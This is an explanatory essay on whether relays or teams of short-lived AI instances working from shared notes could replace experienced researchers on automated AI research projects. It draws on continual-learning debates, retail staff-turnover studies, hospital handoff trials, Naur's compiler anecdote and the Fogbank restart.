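# Can many short-lived AI instances with shared notes replace long-tenured researchers?

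## The claim that written notes can stand in for months of experience

Automated AI research means giving AI systems the work of AI researchers: choosing experiments, coding them, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Much of that work is part of projects that run for months, and people who stay with a project learn things about it that a newcomer does not know. Current AI systems do not retain what they learn on a project as people do. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much this matters, and especially about whether good written notes can make up for it.

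Suppose a researcher spends six months training a new language model and then takes another job. She knows that training becomes unstable above a certain setting, that one of the data sources is full of duplicates, and that an ugly line of code has to stay because she lost a week trying a tidier version. She also has a sense, which she might struggle to explain, of which odd results deserve a second look. If the company hires a person to replace her, he will read her documents, ask her old colleagues questions and be of limited use for a while. The company could instead give the same documents to an AI system, which reads them in minutes, works for some hours, writes notes on what it did and stops. A new copy then reads the notes and continues the work, and further copies do the same until the project ends.

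Project context is what she knew about this one project, as opposed to machine learning in general. The dispute is over how much of it the copies need, and how much of that written notes can convey.

### Why a fresh copy starts without memory

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer in the magazine Transformer, describes how they stay fixed after a developer releases the model, so a user who praises or corrects it in a chat does not change them. Each running copy, or instance, has the same weights and starts with no trace of what the others did.

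An instance holds whatever it learns on the job in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Some windows hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. When a long job fills the window, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the history with a short summary and continues from there. Chatbots that seem to remember a user keep notes in a separate database and look them up. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

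The alternative would be continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job, usually by updating the model's weights as it works. An old obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before.

### The saxophone argument

In a much-discussed 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued against relying on notes. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead that each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel argues that no child would learn the instrument from these instructions, however long the teacher refined them, and that users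 have no other way to teach a language model anything.

*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) gives a version that is harder to rebut. The teacher is gone, and an endless line of beginners waits outside the music hall. Each plays for one session and writes notes for the next. Patel now claims that no text they could possibly write would let the Nth student play proficiently on the first try. He argues that the experience eventually has to accumulate in a brain, and he expects this to hold for many of the skills that AI systems will need at work.

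His evidence in 2025 was his own experience. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools on language models to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. A model did improve within a session. After he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones were good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Compaction also lost useful information. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimization that he and the agent had worked out together, because the explanation for it was missing from the summary.

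That last complaint and the saxophone example support different conclusions. One more sentence in the summary would have saved the optimization, so the episode counts against notes as agents wrote them in 2025. But a beginner can't learn lip and breath control from notes, however detailed. Patel is right about research only if some of what a departing researcher knows can't be taught through notes, like playing the saxophone.

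The students in the analogy also know less than an AI instance does. They have never held a saxophone, whereas an instance that takes over the training project has more machine learning knowledge in its weights than most people will ever get from reading. A closer comparison might be a professional musician who replaces a member of an existing band. She needs the arrangements and some warning about the bandleader's habits, both of which are easy to convey in writing. Whether written notes are enough for a research project depends on how much new skill the people working on it have had to develop, beyond learning new facts.

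### The reply and its premises

The reply, as it applies to research, runs as follows.

1. People and AI instances can write down what matters in project context.
2. A fresh instance can find the part it needs, read it and act on it.
3. Organizations already work this way: staff leave, successors take over, and the work goes on.
4. Copies of a model are cheap and can run in parallel, so numbers can make up for what gets lost at each handoff, the passing of unfinished work to a successor.

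If all of this is true, many short-lived instances could do the work of a long-tenured researcher with no change to the weights.

The argument depends mostly on its first two premises. The appeal to organizations is evidence for them, but it is weaker than it looks. Besides documents, a new employee has colleagues who stayed, and he keeps what he learns from his first week onward, while a fresh instance has only what someone has provided.

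Discussions of automated research often assume that copies are cheap. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to consider a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in thinking labor. The interviews pointed to computing power for experiments as the likely bottleneck. But the scenario assumes that every copy has the employee's own skill set, which is what Patel disputes. The 900-fold figure therefore doesn't show whether a copy that starts from notes is worth one experienced employee.

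*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, is the fullest defense of the first two premises. The proposed method is close to what programmers already do. When an instance finishes a task, it writes a few short memories, which every later instance has in its context window from the start, and long documentation, which stays on disk until it is needed. In the essay's rough budget, half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task. The other half fills up in 50 days if an instance does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, but lasts more than a year if the daily total is 1,000 tokens. By then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues.

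The essay acknowledges that this did not yet work very well, because good notes are hard to write. An instance has to separate what it learned on the job from what was already in its weights, then guess how a reader with only those weights will interpret the note. The essay suggests training for this by having one instance do a task and write notes, having a second instance do a related task with those notes, and rewarding the two results together, with a penalty for length. It offers this as a sketch and reports no experiment.

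One commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from text in its context window but cannot learn to play like the best humans that way. The author answered that Claude can play a newly invented game, though imperfectly, after reading the rules and some examples, and that if an instance wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, its successor would play better. The commenter then gave an example closer to research, that of becoming fluent in a specialized theory that the project itself is still developing. This seems to me the strongest form of the objection, because a fresh instance's general training cannot have covered a theory that did not exist at the time.

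Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a similar view on practical grounds when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. A programmer who joins a company may need six months to understand its code, but Amodei said a model reads the code into its context window and has what it needs. He added that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not one of the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written memory of the work and few other jobs have one. Amodei did not really contest this. He described learning within the context window as like human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term", and noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought this kind of learning, together with broad training, might be enough for AI systems that match a "country of geniuses",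 though he was not sure.

Amodei also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two, so he was not relying on notes alone. His company sells the product under discussion, and much of his case rested on its engineers' reports. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI tools but, by his account, got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. The study concerned older tools and did not test handoffs, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements of productivity to developers' impressions of it.

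In a response to the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research agreed with much of it but disagreed about training. He suggested that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, could do the same for a model. He did not argue that notes would suffice. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn a given thing, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He added that on most useful tasks, something other than learning on the job was holding AI systems back. He was describing the agents of mid-2025, and as the other obstacles fall, a shortage of project context is more likely to become the main one.

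### Whether the weights must change in the end

A middle position between Patel and the defenders of notes is that notes will do for a while, but some of their content must eventually move into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, reviews the available methods, including written memory, retrieval of old documents and training a model to behave without a text as it would with the text in view. Each helps, but none scales without limit, because a window cannot hold arbitrarily many notes and a developer cannot train on every conversation. The essay leaves open whether it would be enough to combine methods, with the system writing notes, retrieving them when needed and later absorbing them into its weights. It also cautions that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. For example, a model may find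 something new in a field of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently.

Sources disagree about how hard the updating will be. According to the same essay, large pretrained models suffer much less from forgetting than the small networks of earlier research, whereas Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Developers can already attach a small set of extra trainable weights to a frozen model, but this works for modest changes and not for large new skills. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a model with 27 billion parameters that adjusts its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) suggests that this work might come to be seen as a turning point. In the test Downes describes, the researchers gave the model a broken version and had it repair the error. Repairing an error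 is different from absorbing six months of a project, so the result does not yet show what a successor to the departed researcher could learn.

Whether notes can replace months of experience affects which could come first, automated research or AI that learns on the job. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate coding first, then AI research, after which the automated researchers would quickly work out the rest, including flexible learning. For this to happen, AI must be able to automate research before it can learn on the job. If research requires months of experience that notes can't capture, Kokotajlo's sequence stalls before automated researchers can develop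 flexible learning. If notes can stand in for that experience, automated research need not wait for continual learning.

The choice between shared notes and weight updates also affects safety testing. Patel points out in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast piece that checks before a model's release mean less if its weights change every day afterwards. With notes, the model keeps the weights that the testers examined, although the notes can change how an instance behaves.

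### Relays and parallel teams

"Many instances with shared notes" can describe two different arrangements. In a relay, workers take turns on one task, each starting from what the last one left. The saxophone students and the successive copies on the training project both work this way. A new worker can learn about the project only from the note or from the full record, the unsummarized log of what earlier workers did and saw. Tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words, is therefore a direct problem for a relay. Orientation, the time or text that each newcomer spends finding out where the work stands, is also a problem because it is repeated at every change of worker.

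In a parallel team, several workers work on one project at the same time. Thirty instances might each test a different training setting and post the results in a shared file. A gap in the notes does less harm here because the instance that wrote them may still be running and able to answer questions. The main danger is coordination overhead, which is the effort lost and the errors made because workers must fit their work together. For example, two instances might run the same experiment, or one might build on a result that another has just found to be wrong.

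A long project staffed by short-lived instances would probably combine a team with a relay, with successive instances filling each role, and it would face the problems of both. Adding copies helps more with breadth than with length. Thirty instances can try thirty settings in an afternoon, but if the next step depends on something that one instance understood and failed to write down, having the other twenty-nine does not recover it.

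There is evidence from hospitals, software companies and AI agents, but the investigators rarely set out to test this claim, so four questions help in interpreting their results. The first is whether the predecessor passed on a summary, the full record, working code, or the chance to ask questions. The second is whether the recipient was a complete beginner or already an expert in the field. The third is what the investigators compared the outcome with, since a chain of newcomers may easily beat a single newcomer and still fall well short of one person who stayed throughout. The fourth is how they measured success. An automatic test can confirm that a program runs, but the successor's ignorance of why it was built that way may not show until somebody has to change it.

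## Staff turnover in shops and shift changes in hospitals

Organizations survive turnover, but this supports relying on notes only if someone has measured how much a change of staff harms the work and what limits the harm. Economists and management researchers have measured this in shops, where staff change often and the effect can be seen in sales figures. Medical researchers have measured it in hospitals, where doctors going off shift leave unfinished cases to colleagues and a poor handoff can injure a patient.

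### Written procedures in a retail chain

Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, analyzed 48 months of turnover data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The damage was pronounced in stores where managers let staff depart from the company's prescribed way of doing each task, but turnover did not hurt performance where managers insisted that staff follow it.

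That is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a project on notes. If everybody does a job as the manual describes, the manual contains most of what a departing employee knew, and her successor can learn it by reading. But the stores all belonged to one chain, so the lax ones presumably had the same manual. Their trouble was probably that the manual no longer described the work. When staff find their own ways of doing things, those ways leave with them unless somebody updates the manual.

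Research drifts from its documents in much the same way. A manager who made the departing researcher tidy her ugly line of code would have harmed the project. A research group therefore has to keep changing its documents to fit the work, rather than holding the work to the documents as the strict store managers did. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. That excludes deciding which odd result deserves a second look, but it includes parts of research such as launching training runs or checking a data source for duplicates. Standard procedures may well make turnover in those parts nearly harmless.

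Even for routine work, procedures may protect against only a certain amount of turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), which covers 30 divisions of a single agency, reports that performance on tasks with strict prescribed standards rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. Siebert and Zubanov (2009), in *Searching for the Optimal Level of Employee Turnover*, found the same inverted U among part-time sales assistants in 325 stores of a British clothing retailer. Among the smaller group of full-timers, whom the company managed under what the study calls a "commitment" system, productivity fell as turnover rose. A long-tenured researcher has more in common with the full-timers. A project staffed by instances that each last a few hours also has far more turnover than any shop, so it is unlikely to see the benefits of moderate turnover.

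These findings are all correlations. People may quit because their store is already doing badly, and managers who enforce procedures may also be better managers in other respects.

### One resignation at a time

*How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) deals with much of this problem by relying on a Chinese menswear company's personnel rules. It uses daily sales and employment records from 118 of the company's stores for 2015 and 2016. Each store had a team of two to seven people, most often three. The company did not lay off sales staff, and anyone who wanted to leave had to give two weeks' notice. Once a worker had given notice, her departure was essentially certain, so a fall in sales during those two weeks could not be the reason she was leaving.

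Kuhn and Yu found that a departure cost the company the equivalent of 63 days of one worker's wages. Wages were a small part of the company's costs, and the same loss equaled only 9.4 days of one worker's sales. A 10 percent rise in turnover cost the company about as much as a 0.6 percent rise in wages.

The losses came from four periods, which contributed about equally. Sales dipped around the time a worker gave notice, when her colleagues were busy helping to recruit a replacement. They dipped again just before she left, which Kuhn and Yu attribute to slackening effort. The store also lost sales if it was short of staff after she left, but this happened after only a quarter of departures, because the company hired during the notice period and could send trained temporary workers to fill a gap. Finally, sales fell for a while after the replacement joined. Many replacements started before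 the departing worker had left, which helps explain why 63 percent of the total loss came before the departure.

The dip after a replacement joined occurred even when the new worker had experience in the company and the industry. Kuhn and Yu conclude that part of the cost comes from learning to work with a new person, separately from learning the job. University of Arkansas' *Attention CEOs* describes a similar result from 38 restaurants of an international chain. Jon Johnson and colleagues found that broken working relationships explained differences in performance better than lost skills and knowledge alone did. AI instances might largely avoid this problem, because a new instance has the same weights as the one it replaces, so its colleagues already know how it tends to work.

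The low cost also depended on who stayed. In partial turnover, such as when one person leaves a team of three, the other two still know the regular customers and where everything is, and can show the newcomer. In total turnover, everyone who knows the work leaves at once, and their successors have only what they left behind. We can learn little about total turnover from the menswear figures. Kuhn and Yu also left out the 30 days around each store opening, one of the few times when a whole team might have been new to the store.

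A relay of AI instances has total turnover at every handoff. A parallel team can soften this by staggering its members, so that some instances are always in the middle of their work when a new one arrives. This would reproduce the overlap in the menswear stores, but sales assistants there stayed for about 2.3 years on average. If every instance lasts a day, then within a few days every member of the team will have joined after the early decisions and will know of them secondhand. A laboratory could make the turnover partial again by keeping one human researcher on the project throughout, but then the instances would be assisting a long-tenured researcher rather than replacing one.

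Several economists have studied the loss of people who are harder to replace by looking at the sudden deaths of executives and star scientists, because low productivity did not cause those departures. Kuhn and Yu argue that such studies probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary turnover, because these people are atypical and nobody can prepare for a sudden death. Their objection makes sense for shops but is weaker for research, where the person who leaves may well be the one who understands the project best. The point about preparation does apply to AI instances, which usually stop at a time their operator can foresee and so can prepare their successors. Since neither star scientists nor shop assistants closely resemble AI instances, attempts to revive documented technical work after its makers had gone are a more direct test of whether notes can replace experienced researchers.

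### What a structured handoff did in nine hospitals

When shifts change in a hospital, the arriving doctor knows medicine but has to learn about the particular patients, just as a new instance in an AI relay has to learn about its project. In teaching hospitals, much of this work falls to residents, who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty. A resident going off shift typically gives her replacement a written summary of each patient and talks it through.

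Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested whether a better handoff would reduce errors. They worked with children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standardized handoff program. Their replacement, called I-PASS, has five parts:

- **Illness severity.** How sick the patient is.
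- **Patient summary.** What brought the patient in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan.
- **Action list.** What the next doctor has to do, or a statement that there is nothing to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans.** What might go wrong overnight and how to respond.
- **Synthesis by receiver.** The incoming doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing one can correct them.

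The hospitals built this format into their electronic records or word-processing templates and expected both a written and a spoken handoff for every patient. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-playing, senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with posters and a logo to encourage people to keep using the method.

At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched patient records and incident reports for possible errors, and residents reported others after their shifts. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients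 fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the program was introduced.

The study had no control group, so something else at the hospitals could have reduced errors over the same period. The handoff program is the more likely cause, however, because handoffs improved and harm that the reviewers judged unpreventable, which better handoffs should not affect, stayed about the same. Residents included each of the 14 written and spoken elements that the researchers checked more often than before. Diagnostic errors dropped by about a third, while medication errors, nearly half of the total at the start, hardly changed. This also fits the explanation, since a diagnosis often depends on knowing how a case has developed, which a handoff can convey.

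But error rates did not change significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handoffs had improved there too, and the researchers did not find out why. At one of the three, the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could have been chance.

For the claim about AI instances, I-PASS is good evidence that the quality of a handoff matters and that people can improve it without spending longer on it. It is weaker evidence that handoffs are nearly as good as continuity, because residents handed over patients in both periods. Measuring what is lost in a handoff would require a comparison with a single doctor who stayed.

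The study also leaves unclear how much of the benefit came from the written document, because the hospitals introduced everything at once and the template's effect can't be separated from that of the training or the conversation. Four of the five parts would be easy to copy into an AI system's notes. Contingency plans seem especially useful, for example "if training becomes unstable, lower this setting first". The fifth part, reading back the main points, is harder to copy because the predecessor must still be there to notice a misunderstanding. An operator could keep the old instance open until the new one has restated the job, but notes in a shared folder don't provide this check.

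### Shorter shifts and more handoffs

Hospitals could avoid many handoffs by having doctors work longer shifts, and for decades residents in many American hospitals worked 24 hours or more at a time. Shorter shifts let residents sleep but require more handoffs, so comparing the two schedules comes closer to the comparison missing from I-PASS.

In a randomized trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that residents made 36 percent more serious errors on a schedule with very long shifts than on one that limited shifts to 16 hours. They expected a larger trial to confirm this, but *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reported that residents made more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts.

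The trial took place in six pediatric intensive care units in the United States. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a schedule with no shift above 16 hours. The researchers chose the order at random and gave each unit four months to get used to a schedule before collecting data. Doctors trained as observers followed the residents around the clock for 72,102 hours, while nurses reviewed patient records. Reviewers who did not know the unit or the schedule then decided which incidents were serious errors, meaning errors that harmed a patient or could easily have done so.

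| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' work per week | 68.4 hours | 61.9 hours |
| Residents' sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

Residents on the shorter shifts slept more and did better on tests of alertness, but they made serious errors more often. The raw rate of serious errors was 23 percent higher on those shifts. After adjusting for differences between units and periods, Landrigan and colleagues put the increase at 53 percent.

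The trial can't cleanly separate two possible causes of this result. A defender of continuity could argue that extra handoffs caused it, since the number of patients whom residents handed over each evening rose in all six units. But each resident also had about 31 percent more patients, because the units had not hired enough residents to cover the shorter shifts.

Landrigan and colleagues think workload is a more likely explanation than handoffs. Handoffs increased in all six units, but residents' errors rose in only three. Two units showed no difference, and in one the error rate on the shorter shifts was about a quarter of what it had been. Residents in the three units that got worse had the most patients to begin with, and those in the unit that improved had the fewest. In the earlier trial, the hospital had added a fourth resident to keep the workload constant, and safety improved even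 though handoffs became more frequent.

Their statistical attempts to remove the effect of workload are much less convincing, as they acknowledge. One version of the analysis suggested that shorter shifts would have cut errors by 46 percent if the workload had stayed the same. When they divided the same workload figures into four groups, the estimated reduction was 26 percent, and with three groups it became an increase of 32 percent, so these estimates can't settle the question.

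The comparison between units is also inconclusive. Extra handoffs might do harm only where the handoff process is poor or residents are too busy to absorb what they hear. The researchers looked for a link with the handoff process at each unit and saw no obvious pattern, but with six units they could easily have missed one. Errors that did not involve residents also seem to have risen, judging by the difference between the last two rows of the table. This suggests that something changed in the units other than handoffs between residents, though a confused handoff can also cause a nurse to make an error.

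Other large trials have not shown much effect in either direction. Landrigan and colleagues cite a surgery trial that found no change in deaths or serious complications under shift limits for first-year residents, and an internal medicine trial that found no change in deaths, though they doubt that the second was large enough to detect one. Together, the trials give no reliable estimate of the harm done by an extra handoff, but they make it unlikely that this harm always outweighs the benefit of a rested doctor.

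### How AI instances differ from residents

Fatigue is the main reason that hospitals accept handoffs. A doctor performs worse in her twentieth hour than in her second, so a successor who knows less about the patient may still treat him better. An AI instance does not get tired. It needs a successor because its context window fills up or its operator ends the session. The hospital trials in which shorter shifts did better therefore can't show that handoffs are safe for AI systems, since the gain came from sleep.

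A hospital handoff also puts little project context at risk. In the intensive care trial, half of the patients stayed for two days or less, so even a doctor who had been there from the start had little history to pass on, while the departing researcher has six months of it. A shift change, too, is only partial turnover. On the shorter schedule, a resident who finished a night shift had about 24 hours off and then came back for two or three day shifts, often to some of the same patients. In the meantime, senior doctors and nurses were there, and a colleague could phone her at home.

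An AI instance that has stopped can't be contacted, but it may be possible to bring it back. If the operator has kept the full record of the session and it fits in the context window, a new copy of the same model can load it and answer questions much as the old one would have. No hospital or shop can do this with someone who has died or lost interest. The operator has to plan for it, though, because compacting a session loses some of what a successor might ask about.

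AI instances also read much faster than people do. The I-PASS researchers recorded handoff sessions that covered about 11 patients on average, at two and a half minutes each, or less than half an hour in total. Much of what an outgoing doctor knows goes unmentioned because nobody has time to hear it. A fresh instance can read hundreds of pages in that time, so its predecessor has less need to guess what will matter. Workload is also easier to reduce. A laboratory with enough computing power can give each instance a smaller share of the project by starting more instances, whereas the intensive care units would have had to hire more doctors.

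Reading only helps with what somebody wrote down or a computer logged. A resident who finds a gap in the notes can examine the patient. A new instance can likewise run the code or repeat a short experiment, but if nobody recorded why the departing researcher rejected a tidier version, it may spend a week finding out, as the researcher did.

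## Two projects whose documents were not enough: a compiler and a weapons material

In shops and hospital wards, the people who understand the work rarely all leave at once. Two well-known technical projects came closer to that. In one, programmers extended a compiler that another group had written and carefully documented. In the other, the United States restarted production of a nuclear weapons material after almost everyone who knew how to make it had left. Both groups of successors had trouble, but for different reasons, and better notes would have supplied only some of what they lacked.

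### A compiler with full documentation

A compiler translates programs from the language people write into instructions a computer can run. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes one that worked very well. The group that wrote it, group A, agreed to help group B use it to build a compiler for a modest extension of the same language on a different computer. Group A supplied the annotated program text, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

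Group B sent its plans for the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans did not use facilities that were already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in group A's documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity and power. Group A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and with their help group B got the compiler it wanted.

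Other programmers in group B's organization later took over the compiler without help from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but many shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

Naur's other example is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further document that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff. They still got stuck regularly because they misunderstood the documents, and the fault finders could easily clear up the problems.

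These are anecdotes, from Naur's own experience or from people directly involved, and he measured nothing. He had no controlled experiments, though he criticizes advocates of programming methods for the same lack. The compiler story is still useful because it rules out the usual explanation for a bad handoff, since Group B was highly motivated and the information it needed was in the documents.

### Why documents could not restore a program

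Naur concluded that group B lacked a theory of the program, using "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person has a theory of something if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a student must know that force equals mass times acceleration, and must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets and recognize similar cases.

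According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what the documents record. She can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world. She can say why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, she can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

This last ability matters most to a successor. A programmer can usually make a change in several ways that all produce the right behavior. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches, but only someone who has the theory can tell which is which. As patches accumulate, the program decays, as the compiler did.

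Naur thought nobody could write this ability down, because it depends on noticing similarities that no set of rules can capture. He compared it to recognizing a face, a tune or the taste of a wine. A document can give design rules, but a programmer still has to judge whether a rule applies to the case in front of her. She learns this judgment by working alongside people who already have it. Naur compared this to learning a musical instrument, and Patel made the same comparison forty years later, using the saxophone.

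On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running usefully for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone. He allowed that complete loss is probably rare, since new programmers usually know something of the original team's thinking. They can also build their own theory of the old program, but he expected this to be slow and frustrating, and the new theory might not match the program text. He advised discarding the text and letting the new team solve the problem from scratch.

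He also concluded that if the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, managers can't treat programmers as replaceable components and should give them permanent positions. A relay of short-lived instances is close to the opposite of what he recommended.

### Restarting Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident II missiles. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. The production facility then closed, and by 2000 only a small pilot plant remained. That year, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to extend the life of the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

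The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. NNSA recognized the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. It soon gave up on the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead program, that this assumption is often wrong.

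Los Alamos National Laboratory published its account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that most of the original staff were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed the process from historical records. In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", involving its design laboratories and production plants, but still could not deliver the first refurbished warhead on time.

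The Los Alamos investigators traced the trouble to an impurity. The old purification process had left some of it in the material, where it subtly altered the structure. A later stage of production depended on that alteration, but nobody had documented it, tested for it or controlled it. The new process removed more of the impurity and so produced worse Fogbank. The investigators then worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

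NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on the production problems, $23 million on reviving the idea of a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Texas assembly plant on standby, including maintaining its technicians' skills. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but they count the $23 million for the substitute twice.

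GAO mainly blamed poor management for the Fogbank delay. Lost knowledge explains only part of it, although people often tell the story as one about a forgotten recipe. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, which left half the planned time for relearning the process. NNSA had also moved money away from the pilot plant. GAO noted that the plant and the warhead were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time.

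NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it conceded only that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. NNSA was defending its reputation, and its denial is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that few records survived. But even a complete recipe would have left out the impurity, because the people who wrote it did not know that it mattered.

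The restart succeeded, and NNSA described the new material as at least as good as the old. The successors came to understand one part of the process better than the original makers had. They could do this because they had a plant to experiment in as well as records to read, and because the government kept paying for years.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

A successor may lack something the predecessor knew but did not record, or may have the record but not understand it. The successor may also need a fact that nobody has ever known, or a skill that takes hands-on practice. Better notes help with some of these gaps but not others.

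Unrecorded knowledge is the easiest to deal with. Examples include the missing details of the Fogbank process and the reason for the departing researcher's ugly line of code. A long-tenured worker would know these things, but better notes would also pass them on. AI systems have an advantage because software can log everything an instance does. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) analyzed 29,260 such logs from coding agents. They contain the code an agent kept, along with the small programs it ran to find something out and their results. Logs are a less reliable record of reasons, because an instance may dismiss an idea without trying it and leave no explanation.

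Shared weights also help with unrecorded knowledge. A person writing a handoff has to guess what her successor already knows, and may leave out something that seems obvious to her. An AI instance doesn't have to guess, because its reader has exactly the same general knowledge. A departing researcher also can't test her notes on a copy of herself who has never seen the project, but an AI instance can have a fresh copy read its draft back, as in I-PASS. The weights can't, however, supply a fact about the project that the author forgot to mention.

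Group A had already discussed the relevant facilities at length, so longer documents might not have helped group B, which failed to see that it should use those facilities for its own extensions. Worked examples of earlier changes might have made this clearer, but a successor will eventually face a demand that resembles none of them. Long tenure made the difference here, because the people who had built the compiler saw the answer at once.

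Copies of one model should misunderstand each other less often than people do, because they start with the same concepts and will probably read a phrase in much the same way. Two programmers with different training can take different ideas from the same page. However, group A's advantage came from having built the compiler, and a common education would not have given group B that experience. Likewise, an instance that writes a note after hours of work on a design has that work in its context window, and its successor does not, even though they share the same weights.

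They also create a risk, because if the model tends to overlook some ambiguity, the instance writing the note will leave it in and a copy checking the note will overlook it too. A person or a different model might have asked about it. The advantage also lasts only as long as the project keeps the same model. During a six-month project, the developer may well release a better one, which would have to work from notes the old model wrote.

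NNSA could not have learned from any note that the impurity mattered, because nobody knew that it did. A veteran of the 1980s would not have known either, but she might have kept production going by never changing the purification step. A long-tenured worker can preserve a practice without understanding it. She would probably have run into the same trouble with the new plant's cleaner process. She might have found the cause sooner, though, because some of the new team's failures resembled ones the original scientists had noted.

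The same thing could happen in the training project. Suppose the duplicates in one data source keep training stable. The departing researcher lists them as a defect, her successor removes them, and the next run fails for no apparent reason. Shared weights don't help, because all the copies lack the same information. A full record would help more than a summary, since it lets a successor compare the runs that worked with those that did not. It may also hold evidence for something nobody noticed at the time, such as the rules that no single agent had yet worked out in one of the experiments described later. After that, the successor has to experiment. A team of instances could test many possible causes at once, provided each test needs little compute.

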